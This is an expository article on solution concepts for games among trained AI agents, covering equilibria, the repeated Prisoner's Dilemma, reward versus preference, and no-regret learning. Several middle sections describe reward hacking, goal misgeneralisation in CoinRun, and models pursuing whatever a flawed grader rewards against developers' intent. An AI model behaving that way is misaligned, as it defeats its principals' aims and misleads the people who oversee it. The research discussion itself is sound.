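# Solution concepts for games among AI agents whose preferences are set by training

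## Games, equilibria and trained agents

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. To make a prediction, an analyst first specifies the players' preferences, meaning how good each outcome is for each player, and then works out which patterns of play would be stable. Analysts usually leave the question of where those preferences come from to other fields.

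That question is harder to ignore with AI agents. Developers choose a reward and train a system on it, but the resulting preferences may not be the ones they intended, and they can later retrain the system. Most such systems also act for someone. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of self-driving cars on a crowded road, which can all coordinate to benefit the people they drive for. Those people are the principals, and the trained system that makes the moves is the agent.

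### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The best-known example takes its name from two suspects whom the police question separately. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a suspect who confesses alone goes free while the partner gets ten years; if both confess they get five years each, and if neither does, two. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, put these numbers on a game of that shape, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

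| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy is a plan for what to do in every situation a player could face. In a game with a single move, a strategy is just an action, or a lottery over actions (a mixed strategy). A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most given how the others play. Here defecting is the best response to a cooperator, because it earns 4 instead of 3, and to a defector, because it earns 1 instead of 0. A strategy is dominant if it does better than every alternative whatever the others do. Defection is therefore dominant for both players, and they end up with 1 each.

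Mutual defection is a poor result by two common standards. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Mutual defection is inefficient because both players prefer mutual cooperation. The other three outcomes are all efficient, even the lopsided ones, since moving from 4, 0 to 3, 3 would take a point from the lone defector. Social welfare, in its simplest form the sum of the payoffs, is highest for mutual cooperation at 6, compared with 4 when one player exploits the other and 2 for mutual defection. Adding payoffs assumes that a point is worth the same to both players, which a ranking of outcomes alone cannot justify.

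A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting but all are better off if all cooperate. Social dilemmas belong to a wider class of games that the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* describes as mixed-motive, meaning that the players' objectives partly overlap and partly conflict.

### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

A solution concept is a rule that specifies which patterns of play to expect in each game. The three that matter most for learning agents differ in what a player knows when it considers deviating.

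Some notation first. Write uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for player i's payoff when it plays aᵢ and the others play a₋ᵢ. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy for each player, p₁ to pₙ, such that no player gains by changing its own alone. In expected payoffs, for every player i and every alternative action bᵢ:

uᵢ(pᵢ, p₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, p₋ᵢ)

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

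In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently. Robert Aumann dropped that requirement in 1974. Suppose a trusted third party draws a joint action from a distribution p that everyone knows, and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player, having heard its recommendation, does best to follow it. In the form that Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, uses, this means that for every player i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ:

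Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0, with the sum running over a₋ᵢ

A traffic light is the standard example of a correlated equilibrium, and *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains it. Two drivers meet at a crossing, and the light picks "you go, I stop" or "I go, you stop" with equal probability. Each driver can infer the other's signal from their own, so obeying the light is best for each if the other obeys it. The drivers could not produce this pattern by randomizing independently, so it is not a Nash equilibrium.

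A coarse correlated equilibrium weakens the condition once more. Each player must decide, before seeing the recommendation, whether to follow it or commit to a fixed action bᵢ. The distribution qualifies if no player can raise their expected payoff by committing. The formula is the same, except that the sum runs over aᵢ as well as a₋ᵢ.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently, so a player's own recommendation gives no information about the others' actions, which follow p₋ᵢ. Every action that a player's Nash strategy uses is a best response to p₋ᵢ, so the correlated equilibrium condition holds; *Correlated optimin* (2026) gives the argument in this form. For a fixed deviation bᵢ, summing the correlated equilibrium inequalities over all recommendations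 aᵢ gives the coarse correlated equilibrium inequality.

Rock-paper-scissors has a coarse correlated equilibrium that is not a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a third party picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability and recommends the same move to both players. If both follow the recommendation, every round is a tie, worth 0. A player who instead commits in advance to any one move also gets 0 on average, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who is told to play rock knows that the opponent was told the same, and would do better by playing paper.

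Mutual defection is the only outcome of the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma under all three concepts. Defecting yields exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so a player who commits to defection raises their expected payoff by the probability that the third party would have recommended cooperation to them. In equilibrium, neither player can gain by deviating, so that probability must be zero.

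Solution concepts weaker than Nash equilibrium are useful partly because they are easier to reach. *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (2025) describes the contrast. Even approximating a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, or at least as hard as a whole class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method, whereas correlated and coarse correlated equilibria can be found by solving a linear program at most polynomially larger than the payoff table. Simple learning rules also have better guarantees for the weaker concepts.

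### Playing more than once

Cooperation can survive in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the players expect to meet again. Suppose they play repeatedly with no known last round, and a payoff one round later is worth δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. This discount factor can represent impatience or the probability that another round takes place.

Consider the strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate as long as nobody has ever defected, and after any defection defect forever. If both players use it, each earns 3 in every round, worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Staying with cooperation is at least as good when

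3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, or δ ≥ 1/3. So grim trigger sustains cooperation in this matrix whenever the next round counts for at least a third as much as the present one. The threat is also credible, because once punishment starts, each player's best response to permanent defection is to defect. Grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation if the players know which round is last. Both defect in that round whatever happened before, so cooperating in the previous round brings no later benefit and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

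Grim trigger is one equilibrium among many. A family of theorems, known collectively as the folk theorem, describes the rest. If players are patient enough, almost any average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided that the game can produce them and that each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, since a player can always defect. Mutual cooperation gives both players more than 1. They also both get more than 1 if they alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which Row exploits Column, which gives Row an average of 3.5 and Column 1.5. Defection in every round is still an equilibrium.

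Having so many equilibria creates the problem of equilibrium selection. A theorem that permits payoffs of both 3, 3 and 1, 1 does little to predict what two particular agents will do. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that each player may aim for an equilibrium slightly better for itself, and the resulting combination of strategies may be neither an equilibrium nor good for anyone. They also doubt that cooperation in repeated games is robust. In Moon and Conitzer's (2015) model of players on a social network, the largest group that can sustain cooperation changes abruptly from everyone to no one as the parameters change gradually.

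### From strategies to trained policies

Agents rarely face the same four cells again and again. A driving agent's move changes where the cars are, and so what everyone can do next. The usual model for this is the Markov game, a game played over many steps in which joint actions change a shared state and give each player a reward. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) lists its parts: a set of states, the actions open to each agent in each state, a reward function for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and the joint action, and a distribution over starting states. A policy π maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. Agent i's expected return is then

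Jᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[Σ δᵗ · rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)], summed over steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ the joint action and rᵢ agent i's reward. (Reinforcement-learning texts write γ for the discount factor, a clash that Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, ranks as the commonest source of confusion between the two literatures.)

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can be written this way with two states, "nobody has defected yet" and "somebody has". Grim trigger is the policy that cooperates in the first state and defects in the second. The equilibrium concepts also apply here, with policies replacing strategies and expected returns replacing payoffs. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) confirms that they nest in the same way even when agents see only part of the state.

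Reinforcement learning methods produce such policies by trial and error. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters, today usually a neural network. The agent acts and receives a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later, in post-training, which changes what the model tends to write. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes three forms of post-training: training towards outputs that earn higher predicted scores from human evaluators, training towards a written set of principles, and reinforcement learning on rewards that the designer specifies. Every stage of training changes the model's behaviour by adjusting its parameters, and nobody writes a goal into the network.

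Garrido-Merchán notes that an agent can treat the other agents as part of a fixed environment without error as long as their policies stay frozen, but not while they are learning too.

### Payoff, reward and preference

Textbook game theory needs only one set of payoffs per player, which represents that player's preferences. On an interpretation that goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, the payoffs are whatever the player's behaviour consistently tends to bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this interpretation is appealing because the theory then applies to a bear, a bee or a firm as well as to a person, with no claims about inner life. It seems to apply to a neural network too.

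Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, objects that choices cannot define payoffs in games, and that talk of an experimental procedure for finding them is misleading. One difficulty is that two agents that always defect reach only one of the four cells in the matrix above, so their play in that game alone cannot show how they rank the other three. To attribute preferences to a trained agent, an observer needs to see its behaviour across many situations, and even then is choosing the ranking of outcomes that best accounts for that behaviour. Here, an agent's preferences are the ranking chosen in this way, which may still fit its behaviour poorly.

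For a trained agent, the single set of textbook numbers splits into three:

- The principal's payoff is how good an outcome is for the principal.
- The training reward is the number that training adjusts the agent to increase.
- The agent's preferences are the ranking of outcomes that best accounts for what the trained agent does.

The principal's payoff and the training reward differ because people find it hard to write down what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a designer whose preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) recounts an example in which designers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top at the moment of release. A policy can raise that height without stacking the bricks. *Inverse Reward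 Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), addresses this problem by proposing to treat a designed reward only as evidence of what the designer wants. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to an incomplete contract, which also cannot cover every case.

The agent's preferences can also differ from the training reward, even when the reward is well chosen. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys and came to pursue keys as well as chests. In new environments with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the true reward.

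A close match between preferences and reward does not guarantee a good result for the principal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) considers models that do what they believe the grader rewards, even against the developers' intent. If the grader is flawed, such a model pursues outputs that look correct even when they are wrong.

These gaps change equilibria. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix gives the payoffs of two principals, but training has left both agents with less taste for exploiting a cooperator, so that lone defection ranks at 2 for them instead of 4. The agents' own matrix is then:

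| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection is no longer dominant. The best response to a cooperator is now to cooperate, which yields 3 rather than 2, while the best response to a defector is still to defect. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both Nash equilibria, even in a single round with no threat of punishment. An analyst who works from the principals' payoffs would confidently predict defection and could be wrong. One who works from the agents' preferences would predict that either outcome could occur, but would still need the principals' payoffs to judge which is better for them. The training reward might give a third matrix, which is often the only one anybody has written down. Principals who understand this may also choose their agents' objectives with the opponent in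 mind. An analyst therefore has to decide whose payoffs belong in the matrix before computing an equilibrium among trained agents.

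## From a training reward to an agent's preferences

The agents' own matrix is the hardest one to fill in. Principals can usually say something about what they want, and developers have a record of the training reward, but nobody writes down a trained agent's preferences. An analyst can assume that these preferences match the reward or try to infer them from behaviour. Either way, the analyst assumes that some utility function fits the agent, assigning higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers.

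### When preferences fit a utility function

Players in a game often face lotteries, because other players randomise or because the world is uncertain. A ranking of sure outcomes does not settle whether an agent would give up its second-best outcome for an even chance of the best one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found the conditions under which one set of numbers settles all such choices. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state four of them for an agent that compares lotteries A, B and C:

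- Completeness: the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: it ranks A at least as high as B exactly when it ranks "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as high as "B with probability p, otherwise C".
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some probability mix of A and C is exactly as good as B.

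An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves the preferences unchanged. For example, doubling Row's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and adding 10 turns 3, 0, 4 and 1 into 16, 10, 18 and 12, and every equilibrium stays the same. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a value such as 4.3 means nothing alone and gets its meaning from the preference ordering it helps to represent.

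Completeness is probably the easiest condition to doubt. Being indifferent between two outcomes is not the same as having no view about how they compare, and some philosophers think that values such as justice and mercy cannot be compared at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that developers who encode a goal as a reward rule out such incomparability from the start.

### Which preferences a reward can express

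The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal that the agent receives. Given the four conditions, the hypothesis is true in a fairly trivial way, because we can define the reward for each step as the change in the utility of the whole history. If the history so far has a utility of 5 and the next step raises it to 7, the reward for that step is 2. But computing such a reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

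Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that this takes exactly one further condition, temporal γ-indifference. Here γ is the discount factor written δ above, except that it may vary from step to step. Write t·A for "step t, followed by lottery A". In terms of utilities, the condition is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

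Putting the same step in front of two lotteries may shrink the gap between them, but cannot reverse it. Preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there is a Markov reward r, with a discount γ between 0 and 1, such that any history h preceded by step t has utility

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

A sensible preference can fail the condition. Suppose a principal would rather keep some goods than deliver them, unless its agent has promised delivery. Let t be the step of making the promise. Adding t reverses the ranking of "deliver" and "keep", which would require a negative γ. The usual fix is to include the promise in the state, much as grim trigger needed a state for "somebody has defected".

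Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, looked for tasks that no Markov reward can express. They treated a task as a set of acceptable policies, and asked whether some reward could give every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. No Markov reward can do this for the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

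Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and it can be restated as an agent dealing with two partners. A principal wants its agent to treat both partners alike, either cooperating with both or defecting on both. The agent meets one partner after the other, whatever it does. Let c₁ and d₁ be the discounted reward for cooperating with and defecting on partner 1, and c₂ and d₂ the same for partner 2. The acceptable policies are worth c₁ + c₂ and d₁ + d₂, and the unacceptable ones are worth c₁ + d₂ and d₁ + c₂. Both pairs add up to c₁ + c₂ + d₁ + d₂, so the acceptable policies cannot both be worth more than both unacceptable ones. A reward that kept track of how the agent treated partner 1 would solve the problem. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves this for reward machines, which are rewards with a small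 built-in memory.

Abel and colleagues also found these failures in random tasks. They drew 200 for each setting, all in small environments, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no Markov reward. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This result matters more for games, because the other agents' policies are part of each agent's environment. A reward that expresses the principal's task against one opponent could therefore fail to express it against another.

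### Whether agents pursue their reward

Even if a reward expresses the principal's preferences perfectly, an agent trained on it may pursue something else. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues this for policy-gradient methods, which use the reward to adjust the policy directly. The agent need not represent the reward at all. If developers reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations got the rubbish there, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it.

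Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward does not necessarily produce agents that aim at reward, because training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a red goal, and nothing else in its training environment is red. Training then favours a preference for red objects as strongly as a preference for reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, yet few people set out to maximise it. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

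The scope of the argument is disputed. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern maintains that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Some algorithms provably converge on the reward-maximising policy if they explore every state thoroughly enough, but Turner answers that no real agent explores that thoroughly. Language models are a harder case for Turner, who has since accepted that they learn about rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins. Training could then reinforce reasoning about reward itself, and some models act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards.

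Another reply accepts that reward need not be the goal, but predicts that competition will turn agents into maximisers of something. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, it would pay a small fee to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to get A back. An agent with consistent preferences avoids such losses. *There are no coherence theorems* presents the general argument in order to criticise it. The argument is that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow strategies that are worse than some available alternative, and that sufficiently advanced agents will not do so. In an economic version of the prediction, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) expect the pressure to build valuable systems to push AI towards coherent, stable choices (*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*).

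The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes when a utility function exists, but it does not show that an agent without one must lose money, so it does not supply the missing step. An objection discussed in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* is that any behaviour, even aimless twitching, maximises some utility function. That makes coherence alone a weak prediction. Even if the economic version of the argument is right, it does not determine the payoffs in the matrix, because pressure towards coherence does not determine which goal an agent will pursue coherently.

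### The CoinRun experiment

The standard demonstration of a competent agent with the wrong goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent with the coin in random places. It still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

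An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so raw success rates can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The training record fits both "go right" and "go to the wall" as the agent's goal. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. They also found that the critic, a component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimate when the agent was touching the wall, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. So the policy's behavior fit the goal of going right, the critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall, and neither fit the goal of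 getting the coin.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare cases matter in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of training situations distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible return can therefore produce this policy. If 90% of situations in deployment distinguish the two goals, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than 0.5 in each, the same policy can lose more than 0.45 on average.

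Their remedy is to keep training on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy. They prove that this works in the ideal case. In grid worlds, existing methods of this kind were more robust than standard training but still sometimes failed. The remedy requires a reward that is correct in those rare situations, which in a game include facing unusual opponents.

### One record of play, many utility functions

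Suppose an agent has only ever met partners who play grim trigger, with δ = 0.9, and has cooperated in every round. At least three utility functions fit that record:

| Agent's utilities | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Averse to exploiting | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of both payoffs | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

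All three agents cooperate, because each values permanent cooperation more than defection. For the self-interested agent, permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 and defecting is worth 4 + 9 = 13. For the agent averse to exploiting, the values are 30 and 11. For the agent that values the sum, cooperating is worth 60. If it defected once, its partner would defect forever, and its best response would be to cooperate from then on, for a total of 4 + 36 = 40.

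In a single round against an opponent who is certain to cooperate, the self-interested agent defects and the other two cooperate. If the opponent is certain to defect, only the agent that values the sum cooperates. An analyst who has only the original record cannot tell which prediction to make.

Unlike rescaled versions of one utility function, which are harmless, these functions imply different choices in situations the agent has not yet met. Training data can leave the same ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that two goals may produce indistinguishable behaviour during training but different behaviour outside it. The two single-round tests would separate these three functions, and payments can reveal more, but other functions would still fit. A better test of a fitted utility function is whether it predicts choices that were not used to fit it.

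### Fitting utilities to agents' choices

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran that test on 108 maze agents. They trained each agent to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, and gave 96 of them a second stage of training, usually with a different object. They then placed every agent in mazes containing two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes per pair. Their model gives each object a score s and sets

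P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A's score is 1 point higher, the agent chooses A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, where guessing would be right about half the time. Training did not require this consistency, since the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects.

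The preferences also reflected the whole training history. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and the agents still placed some value on features of the first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. These agents are small networks in toy mazes, but developers also train frontier models in several stages, so the last reward alone may be a poor guide to what those models prefer.

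The evidence for language models is more contested. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) fitted utility functions to models' choices, and Hadfield and Koh list it among several studies that found behaviour consistent with maximising expected utility. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that measured preferences change with the form of the question, which casts doubt on whether the models have stable preferences.

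An extreme case shows how both findings could come from one model. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. A researcher who asks every question in both orders will see each option win half the time, so the fitted scores will be equal. The model will look indifferent, even though its choices are fully predictable from the order of the options, and anyone who writes the question can determine the choice by setting that order. If an opponent writes the messages that the agent reads, the game should include their wording as one of the opponent's moves.

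Mistakes can also distort a fit, because an analyst who assumes competent play will infer the wrong preferences whenever a model miscalculates its best response. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 evaluation in which the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing on economic reasoning in strategic settings. Current models are far stronger, so that figure is out of date.

### Literal and as-if preferences

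Bergemann and colleagues distinguish two readings of "AI preferences". On the literal reading, preferences are the rewards that the system optimises, even if training has made them too complex for anyone to identify. On the as-if reading, preferences are shorthand for coherent behaviour. If the agent's choices are consistent enough, an analyst can represent them as maximising a utility function. On either reading, preferences usually depend on the agent's instructions, so a utility function measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

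The literal reading would support more predictions. An analyst who knew what an agent was really optimising could apply that utility function to a new game and work out, for example, whether the agent would carry out a threat it had never had to carry out before. But it is hard to know what an agent is optimising. In CoinRun, the reward suggested that the agent's goal was the coin, the critic suggested it was the wall, and the behaviour suggested it was moving right. Only the behaviour predicted what the agent would do at a permeable wall.

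The as-if reading requires less, but its predictions are only as good as the range of choices they are based on. This is a problem for equilibrium analysis, which depends on what players would do after moves that never happen. For example, two agents that sustain cooperation through grim trigger never punish each other, so an analyst would have to stage a defection to find out whether they would carry out the threat.

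Where several utility functions remain possible, the analyst can assign probabilities to them and look for an equilibrium given those beliefs. Suppose that, in a single round, Column is known to be averse to exploiting, while Row could have any of the three utility functions in the table. If Row cooperates with probability p, Column expects 3p from cooperating and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from defecting, so it cooperates only if p is at least 1/2. A self-interested Row always defects, so Column defects in every equilibrium if it thinks Row is more likely than not to be self-interested. If Column puts that probability at 40% and splits the rest equally between the other two utility functions, there is more than one equilibrium. In one, Column cooperates and so does Row, unless Row is self-interested. In another, Column defects and Row cooperates only if it values the sum of both payoffs.

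## Where learning agents settle when payoffs are fixed

The definition of an equilibrium leaves out how players reach it. Trained agents arrive at their behaviour by trial and error. Suppose for now that each agent's payoff is its training reward, and that nobody changes the reward while the agents learn. For a large family of learning rules, the long-run pattern of play must approach a known set of equilibria, even if no agent knows the game or reasons about its opponents.

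### Regret

Regret is how much more a player would have earned with the best single action in hindsight, the others' moves held fixed. Write aᵢᵗ for player i's action in round t and a₋ᵢᵗ for the others' actions. After T rounds, average regret is

Rᵢ(T) = max over b of (1/T) · Σ [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(aᵢᵗ, a₋ᵢᵗ)], summed over t = 1 to T

An agent plays four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that defects only in the third. If the agent cooperates in the first and last rounds and defects in the other two, it earns 3 + 4 + 1 + 3 = 11. Defecting in every round would have earned 4 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 13, so its average regret is (13 − 11)/4 = 0.5 per round.

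A no-regret learner is one whose average regret falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the others do. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews how to build one. The obvious rule, picking whichever action has the best total so far, fails badly. A hostile sequence of payoffs can make the leading action worthless every time, so that the agent earns nothing while each fixed action earns about half the maximum. Every deterministic rule has this weakness, because an opponent who can predict the next action can make it pay nothing. So the agent has to randomise. The exponential weights rule does this by choosing action a with a probability proportional to

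(1 + ε)^(Uₐ/h)

where Uₐ is the total that action a would have earned so far, h is the largest possible payoff in a round and ε is the learning rate. With k actions and a suitable learning rate, expected average regret after T rounds is at most 2h·√(ln k / T). Four times as many rounds halve the bound.

### From regret to coarse correlated equilibrium

Regret can be linked to equilibrium in a few steps. Let p(a) be the share of the T rounds in which the players chose the joint action a. The distribution p is called the empirical play. Suppose a third party draws one of the T rounds at random and recommends to each player the action that player took in that round.

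1. A player who follows the recommendation expects its average payoff over the T rounds, (1/T) · Σ uᵢ(aᵢᵗ, a₋ᵢᵗ).
2. A player who commits in advance to a fixed action b expects (1/T) · Σ uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢᵗ), because the others still do what they did in the drawn round.
3. The gain from committing is the second amount minus the first. For the best choice of b, that is exactly the average regret Rᵢ(T).

If no player's regret exceeds some small number, then no player can gain more than that number by committing in advance to a single action. The empirical play is therefore an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, with an error equal to the largest regret. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) also gives this result. As regret goes to zero, empirical play approaches the set of exact coarse correlated equilibria.

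The agents need no third party for this. Each randomises separately in every round, but they all react to the same history, which is enough to correlate their actions over time. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (2021) proves that if every player uses Optimistic Hedge, a variant of exponential weights, the error shrinks almost in proportion to 1/T, which is faster than the general 1/√T bound above.

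A stricter kind of regret leads to a smaller set. Swap regret compares a player's earnings with what it would have earned by consistently replacing each of its actions with another, for example by playing paper whenever it played rock. Hartline shows that players have no swap regret exactly when the empirical play is a correlated equilibrium. The players who always tie in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example have no ordinary regret, but their swap regret is large because either player would have won every round by replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock.

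### Why no-regret learners defect

In the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix used so far, defecting always earns exactly 1 more than cooperating. Each round of cooperation therefore adds 1 to an agent's total regret, and its average regret equals the share of rounds in which it cooperated. If its average regret goes to zero, that share does too.

Exponential weights shows how this happens. Defection's lead over cooperation in total payoff grows by 1 every round. With h = 4 and ε = 0.01, the odds of defecting are 1.01^250, or about 12 to 1, after 1,000 rounds, and about 145 to 1 after 2,000. The general bound implies that an agent with its learning rate tuned for 10,000 rounds cooperates in at most about 6.7% of them on average.

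All of this holds against any opponent, even one that plays grim trigger. An agent that always cooperates with grim trigger earns 3 per round forever, yet its average regret is 1, because the regret calculation assumes that the opponent would have kept cooperating and that defection would therefore have earned 4 per round. In fact, grim trigger would have stopped cooperating after the first defection. A no-regret learner eventually defects, and then earns 1 per round. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) makes the related point that regret-minimising agents never set out to punish or reward each other, though their principals may still profit by misreporting payoffs to them. The cooperative equilibria of the folk theorem need agents that condition on the past or anticipate how others will respond.

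The prediction also depends on the training reward rather than the principals' payoffs. If training rewards lone defection with 2 instead of 4, an agent that always cooperates has zero regret against an opponent that does the same, and two no-regret learners can settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

### Average play and actual play

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match, and Column wins 1 from Row if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose heads with probability 1/2. Suppose instead that each player responds to the other's previous move, starting from two heads. Column switches to tails and Row switches to match, then Column switches back to heads and Row matches again, which returns them to two heads. Over a full cycle, each player shows heads half the time and earns 0 on average. Any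 fixed action would also have earned 0, so neither has regret.

The learners' average play matches the Nash equilibrium, but their play in any given round is nothing like it, and an outsider who spotted the pattern could win every round. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that in any two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the players' separate action frequencies in a coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) collects results showing that the round-by-round play of no-regret learners in such games can cycle, diverge or become formally chaotic while the averages converge. A developer who deploys the last policy that training produced can't rely on the guarantee, because it covers only the average over training.

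Outside zero-sum games, even the averages need not approach a Nash equilibrium. One reason is the computational hardness described earlier. If no fast method can find a Nash equilibrium of every game when given the full payoff table, agents that learn by playing cannot reliably find one quickly either. Hardness alone does not rule out a learning rule that needs little computation at each step but takes exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium.

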